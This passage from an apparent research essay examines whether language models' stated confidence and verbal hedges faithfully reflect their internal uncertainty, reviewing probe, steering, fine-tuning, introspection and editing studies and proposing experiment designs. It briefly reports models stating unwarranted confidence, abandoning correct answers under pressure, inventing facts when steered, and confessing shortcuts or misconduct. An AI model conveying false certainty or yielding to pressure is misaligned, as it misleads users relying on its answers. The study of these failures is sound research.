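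The calibration comparison slightly favors the probes, because they were trained on thousands of resolved forecasts while the models' stated confidence was left uncorrected. In a separate test on competition mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues corrected the stated confidence of a model trained to be well calibrated. The corrected confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 versus 0.143), but the probe was still better at picking out the right answers.

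Sarfati and colleagues also varied the temperature. As it rose from 0.2 to about 1.6, the share of Eternis-Forecaster's ten answers that fell into the most common group dropped from 66% to 30%, while its accuracy stayed at about 37% and its average stated confidence at about 50%. Stated confidence should have fallen by about half if it is meant to reflect how consistently the model answers. If it is meant to match the chance of being right, it should have stayed constant, as it did, but at a lower level.

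A probe can succeed without the model having assessed itself. Ghosh and colleagues compared their probes with a program that used only the words in each question. At the early layer where a probe first became useful, the program did about as well as the probe or better in nine of 11 groups of factual questions. The probes improved in later layers, but they may still have been partly detecting how obscure the question looks.

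### Stated confidence as readiness to stand by an answer

Miao and Ungar treat stated confidence as a failed estimate of accuracy. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes that it instead indicates how likely the model is to stand by its answer.

Kumaran's experiment, modelled on studies of decision-making in rats and monkeys, has two phases. In the first, the model answers a question and then, in a separate step, rates its confidence. In the second, it sees its answer again and chooses whether to show it to an imaginary user or reply "I don't know". The lighthouse model might pick 1926, rate its confidence at 80% and later withhold the date. The first phase doesn't mention the later choice, so the model can't adjust its rating to match it.

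Kumaran then used AUROC to measure how well the rating predicted the choice and how well it predicted whether the answer was right. The gap of interest is the difference between these two scores. For comparison, Kumaran did the same with the probability the model had given its chosen option, rescaled using a separate set of questions.

The first tests covered Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B with its reasoning switched off, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The ratings predicted correctness poorly, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.68, but predicted the later choice better. The median gap was 0.13 when the models chose from ten labelled levels of confidence, 0.20 when they gave a number, and 0.02 for option probabilities.

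Four models that reason before answering, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, showed much the same pattern on four test sets, with a median gap of 0.16 for stated confidence. Comparing stated confidence with option probabilities is less informative for these models because they have usually settled on an answer in their reasoning before they pick an option. In four of seven comparisons, the option probability predicted correctness less well than stated confidence did.

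As Kumaran points out, a gap between how well a model's confidence predicts its choices and how well it predicts correctness proves little on its own. Suppose a model states 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% confidence equally often, is right that often at each level, and stands by an answer whenever its confidence is above 50%. Its confidence predicts its choices perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.75, because some of the 80% answers are wrong and some of the 20% answers are right. The gap is 0.25 even though the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated.

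To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of each rating that the option probability could explain and tested what was left. Kumaran reasons that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of accuracy, the remainder should predict nothing. The table gives the median results for the four models without reasoning.

| Signal | AUROC for the later choice | AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, with the part shared with option probability removed | 0.64 | 0.49 |
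| Option probability, with the part shared with stated confidence removed | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The remaining part of stated confidence still predicted the choice, but it predicted correctness no better than chance. In several cases, the answers with the lowest remaining confidence were right more often. The remaining part of the option probabilities predicted both the choice and correctness. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a component tied to commitment and unrelated to whether the answer is true. The result also held when Kumaran controlled for question difficulty and for whether the answer was right.

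A weakness of this test is that it assumes the noise in a model's rating won't affect its later choice. A person who overrates their memory for dates will say they are sure of a date and then bet on it, so their stated confidence will predict their bets better than their results. Even after we account for everything a better measure of their memory can explain, the remaining overconfidence will still predict the bets but not the results. We would still call their confidence an estimate of being right, though a bad one. Kumaran's results show that a model's rating and its choice share something unrelated to accuracy, but not whether this is readiness to commit or a mistaken belief about its chances of being right.

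The evidence from inside the models leaves the same question open. Kumaran recorded Gemma 4's activations just after it had answered, before any mention of the choice it would later make. A probe trained on these activations predicted the choice with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with about 0.82 for all the confidence measures together. A second probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. The directions for the choice and for correctness were roughly perpendicular, and Gemma 3 gave similar results. However, we should expect the choice to be easier to predict, because the model computes it from activations like these, whereas correctness depends on facts the model may never have learned.

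Kumaran then steered Gemma 4 along a direction specific to stated confidence, and this changed how often it abstained, so the direction has a causal effect on the decision. Kumaran claims only that the stated rating and the choice draw on a shared internal state, not that the rating causes the choice. Earlier work had already changed abstention by steering along a direction derived from option probabilities, so the decision probably also depends on evidence about the answer.

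The link between rating and choice may also be weaker in small models. Ghosh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models' confidence ratings were almost unrelated to whether the models answered or passed, and most of Kumaran's models were much larger. The Qwen2.5 models gave ratings of 90% or more so often that the ratings could hardly have predicted anything.

If Kumaran's reading is right, a model that hedged according to its readiness to stand by an answer would still be expressing its own doubt in one sense, because that readiness is a state of the model. But Yona and colleagues mean a different state, which is whether the model would give the same answer again. The lighthouse model could answer 1926 in 14 runs out of 20 and still stand by that answer whenever it saw it.

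A model's readiness to commit to an answer also depends on factors unrelated to the subject of the question. When Kumaran removed a cautionary clause from the second prompt, the models abstained less often, although the questions were the same. A developer deciding whether to let a model act unsupervised might want to know how ready it is to commit. But a reader who wants the year in the lighthouse example would be misled if "fairly sure" described that readiness.

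One way to separate the two readings would be to tell the model that mistakes have serious consequences before asking how confident it is. Its stated confidence should stay the same if it is an estimate of accuracy, and fall if it reflects readiness to commit.

### Attempts to close the gap

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy. For MetaFaith, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write system prompts that describe the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and give it examples of hedges. They also tested prompts with the examples but without the description. The table gives cMFG on PopQA, using whichever of the two writers' prompts scored better in each case.

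| Model | Simple request to hedge | Examples of hedges only | Examples plus description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

More than half of each gain came from the examples, and the description added another 0.04 to 0.06. None of the scores exceeds 0.75. A model could reach that score by giving every answer a decisiveness of 0.5, so the prompts may have worked mainly by making the models hedge more. People preferred the new answers to those from the simple prompt 83% of the time, but they could have liked the hedges without being able to tell whether the hedges matched the model's internal confidence.

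Liu and Cohan's results add to that suspicion. When they used a prompt of this kind on four models, the spread in internal confidence between different hedging phrases shrank by 29% to 55%. The models sounded more appropriately cautious to a human judge, but their choice of phrase became less informative about their internal confidence. Such prompts barely changed faithfulness in reasoning models.

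Miao and Ungar used steering to change the confidence a model states. They compared a model's activations when it stated high and low confidence on the same question, and found the direction that separates the two. Shifting the activations along this direction raises or lowers the model's stated confidence. Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence on maths problems was 45% without steering, 18% with strong downward steering and 86% with strong upward steering. For each new question, they used a probe to estimate the model's chance of being right, then applied the steering strength that usually produced that level of stated confidence.

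| Model | Calibration error before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 points | 3.7 points |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 points | 3.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0 points | 10.7 points |

The error fell by a factor of three to 11. But those figures use the average of 50 steered ratings per question, and a user would see only one. The probe makes the estimate and the steering gets the model to repeat it, so the model doesn't learn to produce an estimate of its own, and a developer who has the probe could show its number to the user directly. Since the probe learned from an answer key, the steered confidence follows the model's chance of being right. If the model consistently gets a question wrong, that chance is close to zero, however sure the model is.

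Eikema and colleagues fine-tuned a model on hedged versions of its own answers. It reached a cMFG of up to 0.80, slightly higher than any score in the MetaFaith table, though those scores came from different models. The training needed no answer key, so a model trained this way learns to report its consistency even when it is consistently wrong.

A small experiment on Gemma 3 4B shows how easily such training can fail. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) preregistered the method and success criteria. The untrained model stated near-maximum confidence on 98% of trivia questions, and its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.55). A probe on its activations reached 0.84, so the activations held much information about correctness that the stated confidence left out. Cacioli sampled ten answers to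 each of 2,000 questions and set the target confidence by how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

The registered plan kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on false answers. This removed nearly all the low targets. The model learned to state high confidence every time, its AUROC fell to 0.51, and the experiment failed by the registered criteria.

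In an unplanned step, Cacioli then put the other 893 questions back. The AUROC on new questions rose to 0.77. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled targets stayed at 0.50, so the improvement came from matching targets to questions, not from practice at stating percentages. The trained model's stated confidence was almost always 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%, so it had learned to separate less reliable answers from more reliable ones, but not how reliable each group was.

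The successful version lowered accuracy on trivia from 57% to 50%, perhaps because the training examples now included hundreds of wrong answers, although the filtered version lost about as much. The method also differs from what the title describes. Cacioli's targets are based on the number of right answers, so a model that gave the same false date ten times would learn to state 5%. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can learn to report its chance of being right. It needs replication before anyone relies on it, since the successful version came after the planned one had failed.

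Training for honesty in general may not help much with this. Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to confess its misconduct, but the training did not carry over to hallucinations. This is perhaps to be expected, because a model can report a shortcut it has taken but has no basis for reporting that a date is false when its own activations represent the date as true.

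## How to test whether stated confidence is faithful

A model can get a very high faithfulness score just by hedging at every rare name. Suppose half its questions are about famous things, where its internal confidence is 0.95, and half are about obscure ones, where its confidence is spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7. If it states every famous answer plainly (a decisiveness of 0.95) and puts "possibly" (0.5) before every answer that involves a rare name, its average faithfulness is 0.95. Averaging by level of internal confidence, as cMFG does, still gives 0.92 over the levels that occur, which is higher than the score of any trained model described earlier.

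Yona and colleagues want a hedge to reflect the model's "actual internal state for each specific answer", so researchers need tests that can detect when it doesn't.

A hedge triggered by a rare name can depend on the model's own memory as well as on outside clues. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found directions in models' activations that indicate whether the model recognises a person or a film. Steering along these directions made a chat model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent facts about entities it didn't. But a model can recognise Skerrin Head without knowing when its light went electric, so a faithful hedge has to vary between questions about the same lighthouse.

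### Ruling out clues in the question

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted a method from research on animals, which can't report how sure they are but can decline a test they expect to fail. Each model first answered 447 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 500 obscure factual ones (SimpleQA), in both multiple-choice and short-answer form. In the Delegate Game, the model then saw questions from these sets again and chose whether to answer each one or pass it to a teammate, with the goal of getting as many right answers as possible for the team. The prompt included a record of 50 other questions, with the model's answers and whether the teammate had been right. The model never had to state its confidence, but it could help the team by delegating the questions it was likely to get wrong.

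A model could also do fairly well by delegating whatever looked hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for question length, the share of non-letter characters, and either topic and answer type (SimpleQA) or field and human-rated difficulty (GPQA). For models that return token probabilities, Ackerman also controlled for the model's estimate of how many people would know the answer. Ackerman asked each model what percentage of college-educated people would get the question right, offered seven ranges from "under 5%" to "over 80%", and averaged the midpoints, weighted by the probability the model gave each range. If a model delegated based only on its estimate of what people know, its own uncertainty should not help predict delegation after this control.

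After accounting for the controls, only a weak correlation remained between being right in the first test and choosing to answer in the game. This partial correlation was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four question sets. Few models showed the effect on all four sets, although newer models generally did better.

Correctness is a poor proxy for confidence, because a model can be confident but wrong. Ackerman used a more sensitive measure, the entropy over the model's answer options in the first test. The partial correlation between this entropy and the decision reached nearly 0.5 for the best model and was significant for most of the models whose probabilities were available.

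The surface clues often predicted delegation as well as the model's own uncertainty did, or better. Nearly 30% of the clues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For instance, several models delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, even though they were better than average at those. Ackerman concludes that recent models can detect and act on an internal confidence signal, but that this ability is limited and depends on context. Ackerman also concludes that models have a strong tendency to "play a part".

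The controls could make the result too low or too high. A model that doesn't know an answer may guess that few people do, so controlling for that guess could remove some real self-knowledge. But topic and length are crude measures, so a model could still be reacting to a rare name that they miss.

In a side experiment, Ackerman asked the models how confident they were that they would get each question right. These ratings were mostly more strongly related to the surface clues, and less strongly related to answer entropy, than the models' decisions in the game were. Asking a model how sure it is may therefore be one of the worse ways to measure its uncertainty.

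The game's design also affects the results. When Ackerman removed the teammate and let models pass for zero points, their decisions followed the guessed human difficulty more closely. When models had to output only the decision and answer later, the link between their decisions and entropy weakened but generally remained, so it is less likely to have arisen only because possible answers competed with the "delegate" option for probability.

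Even models with usable confidence signals didn't use them well. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team scored higher than its better player would have alone, by 5.4 points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. These models all date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more lopsided result. The researchers gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice SimpleQA questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. The probability the model had given its chosen answer in the first run predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, the availability of relevant reference material, or features of the question's meaning.

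But the experiment measured difficulty by how often GPT-4o itself answered the question correctly over 20 runs with the options shuffled. It therefore doesn't control for how hard people find the questions, which is the most important control for testing the habit hypothesis. Confidence also left most of the variation in abstention unexplained.

Ackerman's other experiment, the Second Chance Game, tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman tells the model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asks for a different one. In a control version, the prompt says the earlier answer was "lost in transmission". A model that could anticipate its answer should change it far more often in the first version. Even the best models showed only about half the possible increase. For GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Ackerman could rule out random guessing,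 choosing implausible options and adding noise as explanations for the increase on both multiple-choice sets. A model that can't anticipate its answer seems to have little basis for telling a user how often it would give the same answer again.

### Comparing the model with an outsider

Researchers can control only for clues they think of measuring, so another approach is to compare the model with an outside model that reads the same question, with all its clues, but has no access to the first model's activations. If the first model predicts itself better than the outside model does, it may be using information the outside model lacks. Song and colleagues applied this standard when they asked models to judge their own temperature.

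In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of their own output on a hypothetical prompt, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number. They then trained an outside model on the same records. The table shows how often each was right on tasks that weren't in the training data.

| Model and behaviour to predict | The model itself | Outside model |
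|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, features of short outputs | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o, features of short outputs | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Llama 3.1 70B, whether hints or pushback would sway it | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

The advantage on short outputs held in both directions, so it can't simply mean that one model was more capable. More data wouldn't have closed the gap either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. But the advantage disappeared when the task was to predict whether the model would give in to pressure. Models also failed to predict features of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write.

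One of Binder and colleagues' experiments comes close to the lighthouse case. Suppose a model asked to name an animal would write "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If asked for the second letter of its answer, it should give "a" a probability of 70%. On a task like this, the average error in Llama's predicted probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after it was trained on its own behaviour, while an outside model trained on the same records reached only 21.3. The training data contained only Llama's most likely outputs, not their probabilities. So Llama could convey something about the spread of its answers in a single reply, although its results on other features were weaker.

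Binder and colleagues suggest that models do this by simulating their answer internally and then working out the feature from that answer. They point out that the same comparison could test whether a model knows what it knows. The feature to predict would be whether its answer is right.

Results on correctness give much less support for self-knowledge. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) trained models on graded answers to estimate whether an answer was correct. Mistral 7B distinguished LLaMA-2 7B's right answers from its wrong ones better than LLaMA-2 7B itself did.

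Kapoor and colleagues tested what these estimators had learned by replacing the answers in the training data with wrong ones while keeping the original grades. An estimator trained on this data could learn only which kinds of question tend to be answered wrongly. It did about as well as a simple probe, but significantly worse than an estimator trained on the real answers. The full estimator was therefore using clues in the question and checking whether the answer fitted it, both of which an outsider can do.

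Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, compared Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When the models were shown the answers, Qwen was better at judging whether each model had answered correctly, probably because it knew more of the material. To remove that advantage, they trained each model to predict from the question alone whether Llama would get it right. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%.

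This tie is weaker evidence than it looks. Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so a predictor that always predicted "right" would score about the same as either model. The scores therefore can't show which model has more information, and AUROC would be a fairer measure. But Xiao and colleagues found similar ties with other models and methods, so the general finding doesn't depend on this comparison.

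Ties can also arise because models tend to fail on the same questions. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. An outsider that could perfectly predict its own correctness could therefore use the same predictions for the other model and be right about 80% of the time, without any information about that model.

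Ashuach and colleagues trained probes to predict a model's correctness from either its own activations or another model's. On the full test sets, the two kinds of probe generally did about equally well. On factual questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, probes using the model's own activations did about 5% better, a significant difference in all nine comparisons. In mathematics, they did no better even when only one model was right.

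The true advantage may be smaller than 5%, because on questions where the two models' results differ, any sign in the outsider's activations that it will answer correctly misleads predictions about the other model. The study used probes, so it shows that a model has some private information about its factual memory, but not that it uses this information when it hedges.

The choice of outsider matters as well. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that Llama and GPT-4o are too different for Binder and colleagues' comparison to prove introspection. They asked 21 open models which of two nearly identical sentences was better English, and compared the replies with the probabilities the models gave to the sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched the probabilities of a very similar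 model trained from a different random starting point. Similarity between models explained the whole pattern. However, these models hadn't been trained to predict their own behavior, and Binder and colleagues' models were also poor at it before training.

The dispute is partly about what counts as introspection. If the lighthouse model works out its hedge by running the same process that produces its answer, the hedge is faithful, even if a near-twin could have produced it too. Just as two thermometers in the same room can agree while each measures the temperature, an outsider can do as well as the model without this proving that the model ignores its own state.

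*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) adds a control that needs no other model, which is to ask the model the same question about "capable AI agents in general". Twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, predicted how often they would do things like abandon a right answer under pressure. When they could see the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.24 with their behaviour. Their answers about AI agents in general had a correlation of 0.28 with their own behaviour, and other models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.35 with it.

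These are rates of behaviour rather than confidence in single answers, but the study did include capability. Only about 4% of the reliable variation in capability was specific to the model, because models mostly do badly on the same subjects. A test that compares a model's confidence across subjects therefore has almost no chance of detecting self-knowledge.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, reports that a model's explanations of its own answers helped to predict its behaviour better than explanations written by other models that had given the same answers. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

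The results conflict less if we separate them by what the models had to predict. Models have shown the clearest advantage over outsiders in predicting their own short outputs, which depend only on the model. They have shown little or none in predicting whether they are right, which also depends on the world. How often a model would repeat 1926, like those short outputs, depends only on the model. That favours Yona and colleagues' view that faithfulness is an easier target than calibration, but we still need to make the comparison with hedges.

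### Changing the state to see whether the report follows

A more direct test is to change something inside the model and check whether its report changes to match. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets out four conditions for a report to count as introspective. The report must be accurate, depend causally on the state it describes, and not come from reading the model's own earlier output. The model must also internally represent the state as its own, so that the report isn't just a direct effect of the state on the model's words.

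Under these conditions, a model that reads 20 of its sampled answers and then summarises them isn't introspecting, even if the summary is accurate. The last condition rules out cases such as pushing a model's activations towards the word "love" and then asking what it is thinking about. The model may answer "love" only because that word has become more likely.

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, recorded the pattern of activations that Claude models produced for words such as "dust" and "poetry", then added one of these patterns to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before it mentioned the word. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to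 notice one. The injections also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards agreement can't explain the result.

In a related experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. Opus 4.1 usually answered no. When Lindsey also added the "bread" pattern to the model's earlier activations, it tended to answer yes. The model was apparently checking those earlier activations as well as the text.

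So a model's report about itself can at least sometimes depend on its internal state. Lindsey stresses that the ability is unreliable and the setting unnatural, and didn't directly test the last of the four conditions. The experiment also injected concepts, not degrees of confidence. To test hedging in the same way, a researcher would make the lighthouse model's answers vary more, confirm this by sampling, and then check whether "fairly sure" became "not sure".

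Confidence steering of the kind that Miao and Ungar used moves the model along a direction taken from its stated confidence, so it changes what the model reports without changing the uncertainty the report should describe.

Kumaran and colleagues came closer by steering Gemma 3 27B along a direction based on the probabilities of its answer options. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. However, they built that direction from the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so pushing along it would probably change abstention directly, whether or not the model relied on its confidence.

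Other interventions help show what stated confidence responds to. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies components that inflate stated confidence. When the experimenters substituted a different answer, these components responded to whichever answer the model was committed to, largely regardless of whether it was right. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that intervening at the point where the model generates the answer had no effect on stated confidence, which suggests that this confidence comes from a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. The same study decoded information about confidence from positions where interventions had no effect, which is another reason to be cautious about probes.

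### Adding or removing a fact

Changing what a model knows is a more natural intervention than adding patterns to its activations. Researchers could teach the model the Skerrin Head date from text that contains no hedging and see whether it stops expressing doubt.

Tools for testing whether stated confidence is faithful already exist. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes teaching models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, through paraphrased sentences, then testing them with question formats that weren't used in training. Because the facts are invented, the researchers know exactly how often the model has seen each one. *CaseEdit* (2025) reports that a single edit to a model's weights moved most of the probability from the old answer to the new one, and that the model became less certain of the edited fact as further edits accumulated. An edit can therefore change internal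 confidence, but the study didn't examine the model's stated confidence.

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) points out that a model can express 80% confidence in two ways. It can give an answer a probability of 80%, or it can give a probability of 100% to a sentence that ends "I am 80% sure of it". Standard editing methods change the probability of the answer, but the model's stated confidence may not change to match. This is a nuisance for editors, but it is useful for testing faithfulness because researchers can change internal confidence without training the model to hedge differently.

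Removing facts is harder. *Confess What You Know* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model forget a fact about a fictional author. Of six versions of the model, three still repeated the fact, one invented a different one, one produced repetitive nonsense and one expressed uncertainty. This example covers only one question, but it shows that a model doesn't automatically start hedging when someone tries to remove a fact. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) reports that researchers overestimate how much a model has forgotten if they ignore related facts that it holds with low confidence. A model that still sounds sure after an edit may therefore have inferred the answer from related facts that remain.

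*Event-level Knowledge Editing* (2024) tested whether models would answer "unknown" when a new event made a fact unknown, such as who captains a football team after a change, and found that this was difficult for them. This is close to the right test, but a model can learn that an answer is unknown by reading about the event, without any change in how strongly it favours its own answer.

None of these studies measured how often a model hedged before and after an edit that did not target its hedging. Such an experiment could start with a model that was trained on very little text about the Skerrin Head lighthouse and guesses a different date each time. Researchers would make three copies and train each on a few dozen short texts about the lighthouse that contain no hedges, questions or abstentions. The table shows how hedging about the date should change.

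| What the added texts contain | If hedges follow familiarity of the name | If hedges follow what people know | If hedges follow the spread of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date, always 1926 | Falls | No change | Falls sharply |
| Other facts, but no date | Falls | No change | No change |
| Four dates, in proportions 14:3:2:1 | Falls | No change | Falls somewhat |

The texts without a date are the important control, because they make the name familiar without supplying the answer. Researchers would also have to sample each copy's answers to check that the training had produced the intended spread. Training on plain statements might make a model hedge less about everything, so researchers should measure any change in its hedging about lighthouses that none of the texts mentioned and subtract that change.

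### A design with four groups of questions

Editing requires access to a model's weights. For a commercial model, researchers can instead look for questions where the model's knowledge already differs from people's.

Researchers would have several hundred people answer a large pool of factual questions without looking anything up. They would count a question as easy if at least 80% got it right and hard if at most 20% did. They would also sample the model 50 times on each question at a temperature of 1, using several phrasings. They would count the model as reliable on a question if it gives the same correct answer at least 95% of the time, and unreliable if its answers vary and at most half are right. Fifty samples are better than 20 because a model that is right only 90% of the time would give 20 right answers in a row about 12% of the time.

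The hedges should come from fresh conversations. Within each level of human difficulty, the reliable and unreliable questions should match in topic, length and how rare the names are. Otherwise, the model could tell them apart by the clues that Ackerman controlled for.

Four groups aren't enough to separate a model's consistency from its chance of being right, because its answers are both consistent and right in the reliable groups and neither in the unreliable ones. The design therefore also needs questions that the model consistently gets wrong, preferably ones that people find easy, and questions of judgement on which experts disagree but the model always gives the same verdict. The table shows how much the model should hedge if its hedging tracks only one thing.

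| Questions | Human difficulty | Model's consistency | Chance of being right | Expert disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for people, model reliable | Little | Little | Little | Little |
| Easy for people, model unreliable | Little | Much | Much | Little |
| Hard for people, model reliable | Much | Little | Little | Little |
| Hard for people, model unreliable | Much | Much | Much | Little |
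| Easy for people, model consistently wrong | Little | Little | Much | Little |
| Experts disagree, model consistent | No prediction | Little | No prediction | Much |

A real model will probably show a mixture. Suppose it hedges on 5% of the questions in the first row, 30% in the second, 25% in the third and 50% in the fourth. Its hedging rate is 25 percentage points higher on unreliable questions than on reliable ones at both levels of human difficulty, and 20 points higher on hard questions than on easy ones at both levels of reliability. This model's hedges would follow its own state and human difficulty about equally. With 200 questions in each group, each effect would have a standard error of about three points, so the test could easily detect both but couldn't show which was larger.

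Researchers should compare how much the model hedges on questions where experts disagree with how much it hedges on questions of judgement where experts agree and the model is just as consistent. They should count "historians disagree about this" separately from "I'm not sure".

Blandfort and Pawar's control would strengthen the design. In separate conversations, researchers would ask the model how likely it is to answer each question correctly and how likely a capable AI model in general is to do so. If the two estimates were equally good at distinguishing the questions the model reliably answers correctly from those it doesn't, its stated confidence might reflect its expectations of AI models in general rather than its own state.

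Some of the groups will be hard to fill. A strong model is rarely unreliable on facts that most people know. Questions about events after its training data ends are an obvious source, but a model can learn to hedge whenever the date in a question is recent. Puzzles that people find easy and models find hard would avoid this problem, but they differ from factual questions in so many ways that a difference in hedging would be hard to interpret. If researchers can train the model, they could teach it invented facts to fill the group that is hard for people and reliable for the model.

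Even if a model hedged only on the questions where it was unreliable, that wouldn't prove that its hedging depended on its internal state. It might be responding to a feature of the questions that the groups weren't matched on, and only an intervention could rule that out. The design also can't identify which internal state a hedge tracks, because scattered answers, failure to recognise a name and unwillingness to commit to an answer would often occur together in the unreliable groups.

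The design tests whether a model hedges on the right answers, but not whether its hedges have the right strength. If researchers only counted hedges, a model that wrote "I'm almost certain" whenever its answers were evenly split, and made plain statements otherwise, would pass. To test strength, they would have to compare how decisive each phrase is with the model's internal confidence, as the faithfulness score does. The result would also apply only to the prompt they used, since a different prompt can change how often a model hedges.

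## Which expression of doubt serves the reader

A model's hedges could pass all these tests and still be of little use to the reader. What the reader should do next depends on where the doubt comes from. If the model doesn't know when the Skerrin Head light went electric, the reader should look for the keeper's log. If historians disagree about whether the change was a mistake, the log won't settle the question. And if the reader asks who built the lighthouse, they may mean the engineer who designed it or the masons who put it up, and only the reader can say which.

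| Phrase | Where it places the doubt | What the reader can do | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure" | In the model | Check another source | The model would give the same answer every time |
| "Historians disagree" | Among people who have studied the matter | Compare their arguments | The historians agree |
| "It depends on what you mean" | In the question | Make the question more specific | Every reading has the same answer |

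Many common hedges are vaguer than these. "It might have been 1926" leaves unclear who can't rule out 1926, and philosophers of language have long argued over what "might" means.

### Whose knowledge "might" is about

The simplest answer is the speaker's uncertainty. If Sally says "Joe might be in Boston", she means nothing she knows rules it out. This explains why people say "might" when they just don't know, and why "Joe might be in Boston, but he isn't" sounds odd.

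MacFarlane (2008) tests this answer in *Epistemic Modals Are Assessment-Sensitive*. A stranger who saw Joe in Berkeley an hour ago overhears Sally in a coffee line. If she says "For all I know, Joe's in Boston", the stranger has no reason to call her wrong, because she is only describing what she knows. If she says "Joe might be in Boston", MacFarlane thinks the stranger will naturally judge that she spoke falsely. If "might" were about the speaker's knowledge, the stranger should judge both sentences the same way.

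MacFarlane argues against the view that "might" is about what a group knows, even if the group includes the stranger. Someone who hears a recording of Sally a year later could reject her claim too, so he sees no natural place to stop enlarging the group. If it includes everyone who will ever consider the claim, Sally wasn't justified in making it, since she can't tell what all those people know. MacFarlane concludes that the truth of a "might" claim depends on what the person assessing it knows. Sally's claim is true for her when she makes it, but false for the stranger, and false for Sally once the stranger has corrected her.

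In *CIA Leaks*, von Fintel and Gillies (2008) reply that people often stand by a "might" after learning more. Alex tells Billy that the keys might be in the drawer. Billy looks, finds nothing and asks why Alex said so. Alex answers, "I said they might be there—and they might have been." In another example, someone glimpses a black face card going into an envelope and says it might be the King of Spades. Ten years later, the envelope turns out to hold the Jack of Clubs. On MacFarlane's view, the old remark is now false, but it would be silly to complain about it.

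In *Epistemic Modals* (2010), MacFarlane answers that Alex is defending the decision to make the remark, and a person can have good reason to say something they later have to take back. This answer works better for the keys than for the envelope. Von Fintel and Gillies developed a compromise in *'Might' Made Right* (2011). As MacFarlane describes it, "Joe might be in Boston" raises several claims at once, about what Sally knows, what her listener knows and what they know together. Sally needs grounds for only one of them, while her listener can reject the strongest one they have an opinion about.

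Experiments have since weakened MacFarlane's case. In *Falsity and Retraction*, Marques (2024) reports evidence that ordinary speakers' judgements don't support the assessor view. In *Eavesdropping*, Phillips and Mandelkern found the same patterns of judgement for "I think that" as for "might". "I think Joe is in Boston" is on its face a report about the speaker, so a listener's willingness to call a hedged claim false is poor evidence about whose knowledge the hedge describes.

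A model can make clear whose uncertainty it is expressing even if philosophers haven't settled how to interpret "might." A reader could take "It might have been 1926" to mean that the model can't rule out 1926, or that nobody can. Someone who takes it the second way may stop looking, even though the keeper's log has the date. The model can prevent that mistake by saying, "I don't know the year, but the keeper's log should record it."

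### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

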